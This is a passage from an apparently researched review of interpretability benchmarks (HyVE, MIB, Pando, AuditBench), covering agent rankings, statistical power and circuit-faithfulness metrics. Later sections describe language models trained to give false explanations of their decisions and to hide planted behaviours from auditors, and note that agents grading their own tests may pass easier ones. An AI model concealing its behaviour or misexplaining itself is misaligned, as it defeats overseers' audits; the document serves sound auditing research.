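Gemini comes first on task descriptions, Claude on running code and GPT-5.4 on designing experiments. On component descriptions, the order of Claude and Gemini depends on the judge. Khan and colleagues rank Gemini first on this metric when they discuss repeated runs, but Claude first when they discuss cost. Qwen comes last in every row of scores.

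Claude also had the best label accuracy, but this metric hardly separates the backbones. In the repeated runs on 31 circuits, Claude scored 0.78, Gemini 0.76 and Qwen 0.75, even though Qwen's written descriptions scored less than half as high as Claude's. An agent can get 64% from the component's name, which probably explains much of why the scores are so close.

### Where the runs failed

The three proprietary models rarely made mistakes when forming hypotheses. On the 17 components that a person checked, each model had one hypothesis that went somewhat beyond its observations and none that ignored them. Only 41% of Qwen's hypotheses followed fully from its observations. Qwen often started from a valid but general observation and then added specific claims without evidence, such as roles for particular neurons.

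Most of the agents' problems came in testing, where a relevant experiment could still leave the main claim untested. One agent claimed that the attention head in the fraction-of-x model reads the x signal from earlier positions and writes the running fraction. It planned to test this by mean-ablating the head and measuring how much the output changed. That would show that the head matters, but the result would be much the same whether the head averaged all earlier positions equally or favoured the x's. In a circuit that detects spam keywords, the agent claimed that an MLP combined information from previous tokens, which an MLP can't do by itself, and the planned test didn't cover that part of the claim.

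The other common problem was running the experiments. GPT-5.4 designed the soundest ones, but only about half of its code ran. Models got array shapes wrong, misused the helper functions, or forgot that position 0 holds a start marker. Some failures had nothing to do with interpretability, such as not storing the results in a variable with the required name. Each piece of code ran in a fresh process, so nothing carried over between calls.

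These failures led to unresolved components, where the agent used up its three hypotheses without finding support for any of them. GPT-5.4 left more of these than the other proprietary models, while Claude, which had weaker plans but reliable code, left the fewest. Khan and colleagues conclude that a sound plan helps only if the agent can carry it out. That seems right, but Claude may also have resolved more components partly because it set itself easier tests. The agent decides for itself whether a test supports its hypothesis, and a weak test is easier to pass.

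GPT-5.4 designed the best experiments but came third on both kinds of written answer, partly because of the tool interface. Khan and colleagues think better helper functions could fix many of the execution errors. If they did, GPT-5.4 could move up the ranking without reasoning any better about circuits. Someone using these scores to choose a model for different tools should probably look at the individual stages first.

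### How large a gap the benchmark can detect

Suppose two agents label 74% and 79% of the 163 components correctly, a slightly wider gap than the one between Claude and Qwen in the repeated runs. The benchmark's components are a sample of the ones its builders could have made, and another sample would give somewhat different scores. If we treat the two scores as coming from independent samples, the standard error of the difference between them is

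$$\sqrt{\frac{0.74 \times 0.26 + 0.79 \times 0.21}{163}} \approx 0.047$$

The gap of 0.05 is about one standard error. A 95% interval for the true difference runs from roughly −0.04 to 0.14, so the lower-scoring agent could be the better one. Even if the true accuracies were exactly 0.74 and 0.79, the worse agent would score higher on about one in seven new sets of 163 components.

But both agents label the same components, so the samples aren't independent. Some components are hard for every agent, and this shared difficulty cancels when we compare the agents component by component. Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends reporting such paired differences with their standard errors when comparing models.

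Here the two agents get about 121 and 129 components right, a difference of eight. An exact McNemar test looks only at the components where exactly one agent is right, and calculates how often coin flips would give a split at least that uneven. The result depends on how many such components there are, which the two averages don't reveal:

| Components where only one agent is right | Split | p-value | Components needed to detect a true 5-point gap 80% of the time |
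|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 10 to 2 | 0.04 | about 230 |
| 20 | 14 to 6 | 0.12 | about 380 |
| 30 | 19 to 11 | 0.20 | about 580 |
| 58 | 33 to 25 | 0.36 | about 1,100 |

The last row shows roughly what we would expect if the agents' mistakes were unrelated, and its result is about the same as that of the unpaired calculation. The agents' ranking is statistically significant at the 5% level only if they differ on 12 components or fewer. That could happen with two versions of one agent that share a backbone, but it's less likely with backbones from different companies.

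Some gaps between agents are also too small to be significant under any pattern of results. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) shows that an exact test needs at least six disagreements, all in favour of the same agent, which on 163 components means a gap of 3.7 percentage points. Comparing four backbones involves six pairs, and the simplest correction for multiple comparisons divides the 5% threshold by six. This raises the minimum to eight disagreements, which is the entire gap in this example. The same paper finds much worse cases among benchmarks for other kinds of agents. On one with 33 tasks, the minimum detectable gap was larger than the difference between the best and worst scores.

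The real uncertainty is larger than these figures suggest, partly because the 163 components belong to only 84 circuits, and an agent that misunderstands a circuit may mislabel several of its components at once. If an agent always got either all or none of a circuit's components right, the benchmark would carry about as much information as 84 separate items, and the standard error would rise from 0.047 to about 0.065. The effect can be much larger when the groups are bigger. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for these calculations, cites standard errors more than three times the usual ones after allowing for repeated samples of the same item.

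Published error bars are another complication because they often don't measure how much an agent's score would change on other circuits. When Khan and colleagues ran HyVE three times on 31 circuits with 55 components, Claude's label accuracy varied by only ±0.01, which shows that the agent is consistent on those circuits. The standard error from the choice of circuits is about 0.056 for 55 components, more than five times larger.

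The benchmark can still separate some agents, because some gaps are much larger than the noise. On task descriptions, Qwen trails the next backbone by at least 0.38, over five standard errors. Gemini's lead over Claude on the same metric is 2.3 standard errors when Gemini is the judge and 1.3 when GPT-5.4 is. (These figures treat the samples as independent, so a paired test might show a clearer difference.) Such results are best reported in tiers, which *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (2026) builds by going down a ranking and starting a new tier only when an agent is significantly worse than the best agent in the current one. For HyVE's written answers, it would be defensible to put Qwen in the bottom tier and leave the order of the other three mostly open, with some evidence that Gemini leads on task descriptions.

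Small benchmarks can also preserve a ranking better than the calculation above might suggest, if the agents' scores are far enough apart. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) repeatedly drew random subsets of tasks from several agent benchmarks and compared the resulting rankings with those from all the tasks. With 15 tasks per benchmark, the average rank correlation was 0.93. But this correlation covers the whole ranking, and people choosing an agent usually care about the top two or three, whose scores tend to be close. The paper also does not claim that the full ranking is valid.

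More circuits would reduce the sampling error, and adding them looks manageable. Going from 163 to 380 components would take about 112 more circuits of average size. At the training times reported for InterpBench, training them would take between 112 and 900 hours on a single graphics card, plus the work of writing the programs. Running HyVE on all 196 circuits would cost about $345 with Claude, the most expensive backbone. A search over agent designs would incur this cost for every variant compared, and the differences between variants may be smaller than five points.

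Testing on more circuits wouldn't correct marking errors, which *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* treats as a separate source of wrong rankings. Suppose one agent describes where a trained head actually attends, and another describes what a tidy program would do. If these descriptions differ on many heads, an answer key derived from programs will favour the second agent, and adding components will only make that wrong ranking look more certain.

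## What do circuit-localization scores measure when nobody knows the true circuit?

HyVE receives each circuit's location as input. In an ordinary language model, someone has to find the circuit first. Mueller and colleagues' MIB benchmark scores the proposed circuit by its faithfulness.

MIB has two tracks. In the circuit localization track, a method has to find the components and connections that carry out a task. In the causal variable track, it has to find where the model's activations store a particular quantity, such as the carried 1 in an addition.

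### What MIB fixes in advance

Both tracks use four tasks: the name-completion task from the Anna and Tom example, called indirect object identification (IOI); adding and subtracting numbers of up to two digits; multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object; and the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC), a set of school science questions with an easy and a harder part. Mueller and colleagues deliberately combined two heavily studied tasks, IOI and arithmetic, with two that had not been studied heavily.

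The subject models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B, plus a six-layer transformer that Mueller and colleagues trained to follow a known circuit, as in *InterpBench*. The circuit track scores 11 of the possible pairings of pretrained model and task, because a circuit for a task the model can't do would mean little.

MIB also fixes the counterfactual, the second prompt whose activations are patched in. For IOI, this prompt replaces the repeated name with a third one, so "Tom handed the menu to" might become "Paul handed the menu to". Everything outside the proposed circuit receives activations from a prompt in which no name repeats. Submitters tune their methods on public data, and the leaderboard scores them on a private test set, which for IOI contains names and objects that the public data lacks.

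### From one circuit to a curve

Faithfulness, the share $f$ of the full model's margin that a circuit preserves, depends heavily on the circuit's size, since keeping the whole model always gives 1. Mueller and colleagues therefore score a method by the circuits it proposes at many sizes. If $C_k$ is the circuit that keeps a share $k$ of the model's edges (the connections between components), their two measures are

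$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk \qquad\qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 \left|1 - f(C_k)\right| dk$$

CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, is the area under the faithfulness curve, and higher is better. CMD, the integrated circuit-model distance, is the area between the curve and the line at 1, and 0 is best. MIB estimates both by measuring faithfulness at ten circuit sizes between 0.1% and 100% of the edges and joining the points with straight lines.

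Here is an invented example with fewer sizes:

| Share of edges kept | 0% | 10% | 20% | 50% | 100% | CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness, method A | 0 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.17 |
| Faithfulness, method B | 0 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1 | 0.94 | 0.06 |

A circuit with 50% of the model's edges can favour the right answer more strongly than the full model does, because it leaves out components that push towards the wrong one. CPR counts this as a success and CMD counts it as an error, so one method can win on CPR while another wins on CMD. Mueller and colleagues recommend CPR for finding the parts that help a model do a task, and CMD for explaining everything the model does on the task, including the parts that hurt. For Gemma-2 on the IOI task, the best CPR was 3.20, so on average those circuits favoured the right answer about three times as strongly as Gemma does,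 which makes them a poor description of Gemma.

The scale of $k$ matters too. Half of the area lies between 50% and 100% of the edges, and only about 1% lies in the first 1% of edges, where one would look for a circuit small enough to read through. A method whose circuits recovered nothing up to 5% of the edges and everything from 10% onwards would get a CMD of about 0.07, which is better than the best score Mueller and colleagues found on Llama's multiple-choice task, 0.09. So a good CMD does not guarantee that the method found a small circuit.

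### Which methods lead

The direct way to score an edge is to patch it and measure the change in the margin, but this takes a separate run of the model for every edge. Attribution methods estimate all the changes at once from gradients. For an edge from component $u$ to component $v$, edge attribution patching (EAP) computes

$$\widehat{\text{effect}} = (a_u - a_u')\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial a_v}$$

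where $a_u$ and $a_u'$ are $u$'s outputs on the original and counterfactual prompts, and the gradient gives the margin's sensitivity to $v$'s input. The estimate is poor where the model is strongly non-linear. A variant called EAP-IG averages the gradient over several steps between the two prompts, and it can take those steps either in the input embeddings or in the activations of each layer.

EAP-IG with steps in the inputs did best on average on both measures. Its CMD was between 0.00 and 0.04 on IOI and arithmetic, and up to 0.22 on the harder science questions. Choosing edges at random gives about 0.75, the value the formula gives if circuits recover nothing until they include the whole model. Methods that select whole nodes did badly on CMD, partly because MIB counts all of a node's outgoing edges toward the circuit's size.

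Exact patching of every edge had the best CMD on the IOI task in GPT-2, at 0.02, but its CMD on the same task in Qwen was 0.49. Mueller and colleagues ran it on fewer examples because it is slow. They also note that it measures the effect of each edge separately, and removing many edges together can have a quite different effect.

In the BlackboxNLP 2025 shared task, three teams entered eight new methods in the circuit track. Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025) combined existing methods in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*. Their hybrid averages the edge scores of three EAP variants with those of a slower pruning method that starts from EAP-IG's results. Another team improved how circuits are built from edge scores by resampling the training data, discarding edges whose estimated effect kept changing sign, and controlling the proportion of edges with positive effects.

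The hybrid raised the best CPR on IOI from 2.30 to 2.43 for GPT-2 and from 1.63 to 1.88 for Qwen. The edge-selection method raised it from 2.08 to 2.39 for Llama. Gains on CMD were about 0.01, but on Llama's multiple-choice task the edge-selection method scored 0.45, five times worse than plain EAP. Mondorf and colleagues entered only three of the 11 pairings, and they report that their hybrid had the best overall CMD and CPR on the leaderboard. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, the organisers' report, concludes that no method clearly won and that the best one seems to depend on the metric.

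The small CMD gains are also somewhat suspect because the organisers' table, which they describe as private-test results, repeats the figures from MIB's main table in its baseline rows. Mueller and colleagues report different figures for the private set. For example, plain EAP on Qwen's multiple-choice task has a CMD of 0.07 in the main table and 0.12 on the private set, which has only 50 questions. On GPT-2's IOI task, exact patching scores 0.01 on the private set, ahead of every entry. Differences of 0.01 are too small to justify choosing one method over another.

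*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) has a similarly close result. It tested an attribution method called RelP, which takes gradients through a version of the model whose non-linear steps are frozen at their current values. The paper describes RelP as the best attribution method on MIB. On Llama, the only model it reports, RelP's CMD averaged 0.08 over five tasks, the same as plain EAP's. To three decimals, the averages of the five published scores are 0.084 for RelP and 0.080 for EAP. The paper gives results for the best-performing RelP variant and takes the older methods' scores from the MIB paper.

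RelP may still be the better tool for finer work. Arora and colleagues' main experiments look for individual neurons, which the MIB circuit test does not measure because its circuits are built from attention heads and MLPs. On a subject-verb agreement task, they needed only about 200 neurons to reproduce Llama's behaviour almost perfectly.

### Looking for a variable

In the causal variable track, the benchmark supplies a hypothesis about how the model solves a task, written as a small program with named variables. The method has to identify which features of which activations hold a given variable. The benchmark tests the result with an interchange intervention, the swap that InterpBench also uses in training.

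Take 17 + 25 as the base problem and 30 + 47 as the counterfactual. The base carries a one and the counterfactual doesn't. If we set the program's carry variable to its counterfactual value, its answer changes from 42 to 32. If the method has found the right features, replacing only those features in the language model should also change its answer to 32. The score is the percentage of cases in which the two answers agree. (IOI uses a squared error instead.)

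The best baseline was distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns directions in activation space by training on the program's predictions. In the multiple-choice task, one variable is the position of the right answer in the list. For this variable in Llama, DAS averaged 77% across layers, compared with 66% for selected single neurons and 58% for selected sparse autoencoder (SAE) features. Mueller and colleagues conclude that SAE features were no better than neurons here. But DAS has to be given the right hypothesis, which is an advantage over SAEs that an agent exploring an unfamiliar model would not have.

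One team entered this track of the shared task, with two versions of DAS that add a non-linear step. On Llama, the simpler version raised the score for finding a city's country from 58% to 70%, but did not improve the score for finding the carried one in addition (53%, against 54% for DAS). *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* warns that a flexible enough non-linear method can find almost any variable, including one the model doesn't have, and calls for further checks that the gains are real.

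Llama may have no variable for the carried one. When Mueller and colleagues used counterfactuals that changed only the carry, DAS seemed to locate it in Llama's middle layers, but DAS failed completely with randomly chosen counterfactuals. In the first set, the carry always changed together with the tens digit of the answer, so DAS had probably found that digit instead.

### The ablation helps to define the circuit

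Researchers ablate a component, or remove its contribution, by replacing its activations with zeros, averages or values from another prompt. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, examined how much such choices affect the score of a fixed circuit. They compared seven earlier papers and found that no two used the same procedure.

Miller and colleagues mainly studied the best-known circuit, a set of 26 attention heads in GPT-2 small for the name-completion task. Its discoverers had reported that it recovered 87% of the model's margin between the right and wrong names. Miller and colleagues kept the circuit fixed and varied the test. Ablating edges instead of whole heads raised the figure, in one setting to well over 100%. Replacing activations with those from another prompt gave lower figures than replacing them with averages, and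 ablating at every token position lowered the figures further. Some combinations gave scores below zero, meaning that the circuit favoured the wrong name.

The order of the arithmetic also mattered, since averaging the margins before taking the percentage gave a much lower result than computing a percentage for each prompt and averaging those. The percentages for single prompts varied widely around the average, and a few were in the tens of thousands. A circuit can therefore look faithful because overshoots on some prompts cancel shortfalls on others.

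Miller and colleagues think some choices between these procedures have a correct answer, since a circuit specified by its edges should be tested at the level of edges. For other choices they think there is often no correct answer, and they show why with the compiled Tracr model that computes the fraction of tokens so far that are x. Its attention head reads the token positions directly from the input. Positions are the same for every input of a given length, so patching that connection from another prompt changes nothing, and by this test the connection is not part of the circuit. Setting the connection to zero destroys the position information, so by that test it is part of the circuit.

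Earlier researchers ran search methods with one kind of ablation but scored them against the circuit for another kind, and concluded that the methods made errors. When Miller and colleagues matched the answer key to the ablation, all three methods they tested recovered the circuit perfectly. So even when the answer key is compiled from a program, correct work can be scored as wrong if the agent and the builder of the key use different kinds of ablation.

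A year later, Mueller and colleagues cited this finding in MIB when they fixed one counterfactual for every prompt, and they wrote that the counterfactual largely defines the task. This makes methods comparable, but other questions would also be reasonable. On IOI, patching in a prompt with a third name leaves intact whatever components make the model predict a name, so a circuit can omit them without lowering its score. A researcher who wanted to know why GPT-2 produces a name at all would need a different test and would get a different circuit.

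The fixed test also favours methods that search under conditions similar to the test's. Circuits found by patching in counterfactual activations scored better than circuits found with average activations, and Mueller and colleagues say they expected this because of that similarity.

### Different circuits, same score

Even with the test settled, different circuits can get a faithfulness score of 1. Suppose three attention heads add 4, 3 and −3 to the margin for the right answer, and nothing else in the model matters. The full model and a circuit with only the first head both have a margin of 4, so that circuit's faithfulness is 1. But patching the second head alone would cut the model's margin from 4 to 1, so an explanation that leaves it out is missing something important.

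Researchers sometimes add a second test, completeness, which ablates the circuit and keeps everything else. Arora and colleagues use it alongside faithfulness, and a perfect circuit scores 0 because none of the behaviour should remain. In the example, the two remaining heads add up to 0, so the one-head circuit passes this test as well. Mueller and colleagues left completeness out of MIB's scores because it is easy to ruin a model's performance without ablating the whole circuit. A good score is therefore weak evidence that the circuit is whole. Backup components can also make a faithful circuit fail the test. If either of two heads could do the job alone, each is a small circuit that looks faithful, but removing one leaves the other working.

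### Checking the scores against a known circuit

MIB's specially trained transformer allows a check on the proxy, because Mueller and colleagues know which of its edges belong to the circuit. For this model they report AUROC, the probability that a method gives a randomly chosen circuit edge a higher score than a randomly chosen edge outside the circuit. Guessing gives 0.5 in expectation. The next table sets this beside the same methods' CMD on IOI, the task the specially trained model also does, in two naturally trained models:

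| Method | AUROC, known circuit (higher is better) | CMD, GPT-2 (lower is better) | CMD, Qwen (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG, steps in activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| EAP, average activations | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| EAP, learned constant activations | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Learned mask over edges (UGS) | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| EAP, counterfactual activations | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
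| EAP-IG, steps in inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Similarity of activations, no interventions (IFR) | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| Node attribution with IG | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Random | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Node attribution | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |

The two rankings agree only loosely. The rank correlation between AUROC and CMD is about 0.7 for CMD measured on Qwen and about 0.1 for CMD measured on GPT-2. Most of that difference is due to exact patching, which has the best CMD on GPT-2 and the worst AUROC. Without it, the GPT-2 correlation rises to about 0.5.

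CMD seems to help with coarse choices, such as preferring edge attribution to node attribution, but it is less useful for choosing among the better methods. EAP-IG with steps in the inputs scores best overall on CMD and CPR, but at recovering the known circuit it ties for sixth out of 11 with a method that makes no interventions. Counterfactual activations score far better than mean activations on GPT-2 (0.03 against 0.29) but slightly worse on the known circuit.

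This comparison calls for caution because it rests on one small engineered model, and differences of a few hundredths in AUROC may be noise. An AUROC of 0.28 is also odd for a method that measures every effect exactly, because it means the method systematically ranked circuit edges below the others. That could reflect the small sample of prompts or something peculiar to the model. The disagreement between CMD and AUROC could also have two causes: CMD may be a poor measure of the methods, or the methods may behave differently on an engineered network. Mueller and colleagues' results can't separate these causes because they give no CMD for the engineered model. The test by Geng and colleagues described earlier did use a single model, and it found that faithfulness ranked some partly wrong circuits in the wrong order.

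The most useful next step would be to run the new methods on the specially trained model and compute both AUROC and CMD. Anyone could do this with little compute, because the model's design is public and the model is tiny by current standards. The shared task's results table leaves the known-circuit column blank for every entry, so it doesn't show whether the new methods find circuits more accurately or only produce ones that score better on faithfulness.

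### What an agent could show on MIB

An agent working on MIB would have to choose among methods, because none was best on all 11 pairings. Choosing the best baseline for each pairing with hindsight would lower the average CMD from 0.068, for EAP-IG with steps in the inputs, to 0.055. An agent could try to get some of that improvement by comparing methods on the validation data. It could also tune the number of gradient steps, combine scores as the hybrid does, or discard unstable edges. A score on held-out prompts is a reasonable way to compare agents on these ordinary engineering skills, provided the gaps between agents are larger than the differences between MIB's public and private sets. A comparison should also record how much computation was used. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* does not evaluate running time, and Mueller and colleagues left out any run that took over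 a week.

A submission to the MIB leaderboard is a list of edge scores or a set of circuits, and its score doesn't depend on whether the agent knows what the components do. An agent could therefore rank first without being able to explain why any head matters. Khan and colleagues built their benchmark for this reason, noting that the existing circuit datasets test localization while explaining the components still takes mostly human analysis.

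MIB also fixes the hardest choices before the agent starts. In open research the agent would have to choose a behaviour worth explaining, write the counterfactual prompts and decide what to ablate, and Miller and colleagues found that these choices can change which circuit is correct. The causal variable track also supplies the hypothesis. Its leaderboard accepts only a location for the variable, so an agent that examined Llama's arithmetic and concluded, perhaps rightly, that the model has no carry variable would score higher by guessing a location than by submitting nothing.

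## What do language models with planted behaviours show about which tools and agents to choose?

MIB tests whether a method finds the right parts of a model, but not whether knowing those parts helps anyone predict what the model will do. Pando and AuditBench can test this because their subject models have planted behaviours. Each keeps its setup of investigating language models fixed and varies the tools, so their results are more useful for choosing tools than for choosing agents.

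### Pando's hidden rules

Zhong and colleagues designed Pando to avoid a problem with earlier tests of white-box tools. If good prompting can reveal a model's planted behaviour, a white-box tool may appear to help when the agent has only prompted better. They call this the elicitation confounder and control for it by varying how truthfully the subject models explain themselves.

Each of the 720 subject models is a copy of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, trained to answer one of three yes-or-no questions: whether to buy a car, whether to watch a film, or whether a request breaks a policy. Every input has ten named fields, five numbers and five categories with two possible values each. The planted decision tree uses one to four of these fields. For the policy question, for example, one branch might lead to "yes" when oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above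 70.

A third of the models learned to give only an answer. Another third learned to add a true reason, such as "yes, because oversight = Low and risk > 70". The rest learned to give the right answer followed by a false reason, taken from a second tree that shares no fields with the real one. Zhong and colleagues trained 20 models for each combination of scenario, tree depth and explanation type, and kept only those that followed their rule on more than 95% of test inputs.

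The agent sees ten random inputs with the subject model's answers, plus the output of at most one tool run on those same inputs. GPT-5.1 writes down a rule, and GPT-4.1 applies it to 90 other inputs. Accuracy is how often GPT-4.1's answers match the subject model's. A further measure, field F1, ignores the thresholds and is based only on whether the rule names the right fields, with penalties for both missing and extra ones. The agent doesn't choose its own inputs, so Pando tests how well an agent interprets evidence but not how well it plans experiments.

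### How much a white-box tool can add

Zhong and colleagues also proved a limit on what a white-box tool can contribute. Let $D$ be the labelled examples, $V$ any explanation drawn from the model, $W$ the tool's output, $X$ a new input and $Y$ the model's answer to it. Compare two ideal predictors that both see $D$, $V$ and $X$, only one of which also sees $W$, and let $G$ be that one's lead in accuracy. Then

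$$0 \le G \le \sqrt{\frac{I(Y;W \mid D,V,X)}{2}}$$

The conditional mutual information $I(Y;W \mid D,V,X)$ measures how much the tool's output reduces uncertainty about the model's answer, on average, for someone who already has the examples, the explanation and the new input. It can't be negative because an ideal predictor can ignore a useless tool.

The upper limit comes from bounding how far the tool's output can shift a prediction. An ideal predictor who gives "yes" a probability of $q$ picks the likelier answer and is right with probability $\tfrac{1}{2} + |q - \tfrac{1}{2}|$. If the tool's output moves $q$ to $q'$, the probability of being right rises by at most $|q' - q|$. Pinsker's inequality then limits the average size of this shift in terms of the information the output carries.

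If a model truthfully names the fields and thresholds in its rule whenever someone prompts it for a reason, a few explanations reveal nearly the whole rule, and even a perfect white-box tool can add almost nothing. A benchmark made only of such models could not show that white-box tools are useful.

The limit is tightest when the extra information is close to zero. A tool that adds 0.02 nats per answer (about 0.03 bits) can add at most 10 percentage points. For a tool that adds a full bit, the formula allows 59 points, although even an ideal predictor could not gain more than 50 on a yes-or-no question.

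The limit also applies only to ideal predictors. A real agent can benefit from a tool that adds no new information if the tool does reasoning the agent would have done badly, and it can do worse if the output distracts it. Pando's results suggest that both happened.

### Which tools helped

The table gives average accuracy for each group of models, with field F1 for the models that learned no explanations. Each accuracy is an average over 240 models, with a 90% confidence interval of about ±2 points.

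| Evidence beyond the ten examples | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation | Field F1, no explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% | 61.6% |
| Prefilling (black-box) | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% | 65.7% |
| RelP (gradient-based) | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% | 78.4% |
| Plain gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% | 73.6% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% | 62.1% |
| Similarity of activations to words | 74.6% | 73.5% | 75.1% | 62.4% |
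| SAE features chosen by gradient | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% | 63.2% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% | 60.2% |
| No tool; vote among possible trees | 77.1% | 76.3% | 78.5% | 68.0% |

Prefilling means writing the start of the model's reply (here, its answer followed by "because") and letting the model finish the sentence. The logit lens applies the model's final output step to activations in earlier layers, to see which words would be most likely at that point. Circuit tracing builds a graph of sparse features and the influence each has on later ones.

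Prefilling was the best choice for models that tell the truth about themselves and the worst for models that don't, where the agent did worse with it than with no tool. The agent repeated some of the models' false reasons, naming fields from the decoy tree 21.8% of the time, against 15.2% expected by chance. An investigator studying a real model doesn't know which kind of explanation to expect, so RelP looks like the safest choice. Its lowest accuracy across the three groups was 78.7%, compared with 75.8% for plain gradients and 73.1% for prefilling.

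Zhong and colleagues describe the remaining white-box tools as scoring within about a point of the no-tool baseline. Circuit tracing did slightly worse, falling 1.7 points short on models without explanations and 2.3 points short on truthful ones. This may be because its output was so long that they had to cut it to roughly 200,000 tokens to fit GPT-5.1's input.

The last row makes the gradient results less impressive. The method there uses neither a language model nor the subject model's internals. It samples 200,000 decision trees, discards those that contradict the ten examples and takes a majority vote among the rest. It beat GPT-5.1 working from the same examples by 2.1 to 3.5 points, about as much as plain gradients did. It had an unfair advantage because it assumes that the rule is a decision tree. Even so, GPT-5.1 evidently did not make full use of the ten examples, and some of the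 benefit of gradients may have come from compensating for weak reasoning. RelP beat the voting method by about three points in two groups and by only 0.2 in the third, although its lead on field F1 was larger. An investigator could perhaps gain as much accuracy from a better reasoner as from a better tool.

How well Pando separates tools depends on the depth of the tree. With one field, most agents are right about 95% of the time. With two, RelP leads the agent without tools by 6.5 points. With four, every agent scores between 57% and 61%, and a simple rule that copies the answer of the most similar example scores 59%. A four-field tree has 16 branches, and ten examples can reach at most ten of them, so no agent can learn the whole rule from the examples. Field F1 still separates the tools at this depth, with 56.7% for RelP and 34.0% for the agent without tools. A benchmark score can therefore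 fail to rank tools when tasks are too hard as well as when they are too easy, and anyone choosing a tool by Pando's overall accuracy is relying mostly on the two- and three-field models.

### Why gradients tracked the rule and other tools did not

To find out what each tool was picking up, Zhong and colleagues took the 80 car-buying models without explanations and scored how strongly each tool's output pointed to each of the five categorical fields. For gradient tools, the score was the total gradient over the words for that field. For the logit lens, it was the value given to the field's name, and for SAE tools it was the total activation of features whose descriptions mention the field. They then measured how much of the variation in these scores came from three sources:

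| Tool | Which field it is | The field's value | Whether the rule uses the field |
|---|---|---|---|
| RelP | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.56 |
| Plain gradients | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.19 |
| Logit lens | 0.47 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| SAE features, favouring unusual ones | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| SAE features, most active | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| SAE features, chosen by gradient | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Whether the model's rule used a field explained more than half of the variation in RelP's scores. For the logit lens, almost half of the variation depended on which field was being scored, regardless of the rule. Among models whose rules left out the field being scored, the logit lens scored "price" about eight points higher than "brand". Being in the rule raised a field's logit lens score by less than one point.

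Zhong and colleagues describe this as a difference between representing the task and computing the decision. A model reading about a black BMW has active features for cars, brands and prices whether or not they affect its answer. One model's only rule was to say yes to used cars. Its SAE output listed features for the BMW brand and vehicle safety, and some feature descriptions mentioned condition, but nothing in the output distinguished the field that determined the answer from the others. A gradient measures how much the answer would change if the input changed, which is much closer to what the agent needs to know. For the same input, RelP gave the car's condition the highest score, 7.85, though price was close at 6.82.

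They also tested how well each tool's scores predicted whether the model's rule used a given field. RelP and plain gradients each got an AUC above 0.79 for all ten fields, while the SAE scores got an average AUC of about 0.50, which is chance.

This is strong evidence about these tools on this task, but the task suits gradient tools. The correct answer is a list of named input fields with conditions, and the gradient tools report one importance score per field. Their output also came with an instruction that high-scoring fields are more likely to belong to the rule. An SAE can do well here only if someone has written suitable descriptions of its features, and neither of Pando's SAE measurements can distinguish a poor description from a poor feature. If the task were to identify a topic the model was processing without mentioning, a tool that reports what the model represents might work better.

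Still, MIB gave similar results. Gradient-based attribution led its circuit track, and SAE features did no better than single neurons at locating variables. The two benchmarks score quite different things, so their agreement makes it less likely that gradients won on Pando only because of its format.

### AuditBench's 56 models

In AuditBench, the agent must name the behaviour planted in a model, with far fewer hints about what kind of answer to expect. The subjects are 56 copies of Llama 3.3 70B, trained to play a fictional model called PRISM-4. They cover every combination of 14 behaviours, two ways of planting a behaviour and two ways of discouraging the model from confessing to it.

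Sheshadri and colleagues planted behaviours either by demonstration or by description. For demonstration, they trained a model on 3,000 conversations in which the assistant shows the behaviour and 3,000 ordinary ones. For description, they trained it on 40,000 synthetic documents about fictional evaluations in which researchers observed the behaviour in PRISM-4. A model trained on these documents learns to behave as they describe it.

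Many of the resulting models confessed when pressed. To prevent this, Sheshadri and colleagues used one language model to extract confessions and another to rewrite them as replies that reveal nothing. They then trained the models on the rewritten replies, using either supervised fine-tuning (SFT) or Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which also uses the original confessions as bad examples. The KTO models confessed less often than the SFT models.

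The investigator runs on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. In every test it can chat with the subject model and set that model's system prompt, and it gets one extra tool. It writes up to 25,000 tokens and then submits its ten guesses. Sheshadri and colleagues ran it 16 times with each tool on each model, or 896 times per tool. With chat alone, the investigator named the planted behaviour in 35.5% of runs.

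Three black-box tools did far better, but only after Sheshadri and colleagues extended them. One has the subject model continue raw text outside any chat format, another has it write the user's next message instead of its own reply, and the third is prefilling. In their simple forms, these tools had success rates between 34.5% and 35.0%, no better than chat alone. In the extended, "scaffolded" versions, a second language model writes 20 or 100 varied inputs at a time and returns all the results to the agent. Success rose to 58.0% for text completion, 53.2% for user messages and 51.6% for prefilling.

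The white-box tools were two kinds of steering, an SAE, the logit lens and activation oracles. Steering adds a vector to the model's activations to push its replies towards, for example, honesty. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Across all 56 models, the five tools average about 35% success, no better than chat alone. This is partly because steering towards honesty cut success to 22.3%. The other four tools average roughly 38% or 39%.

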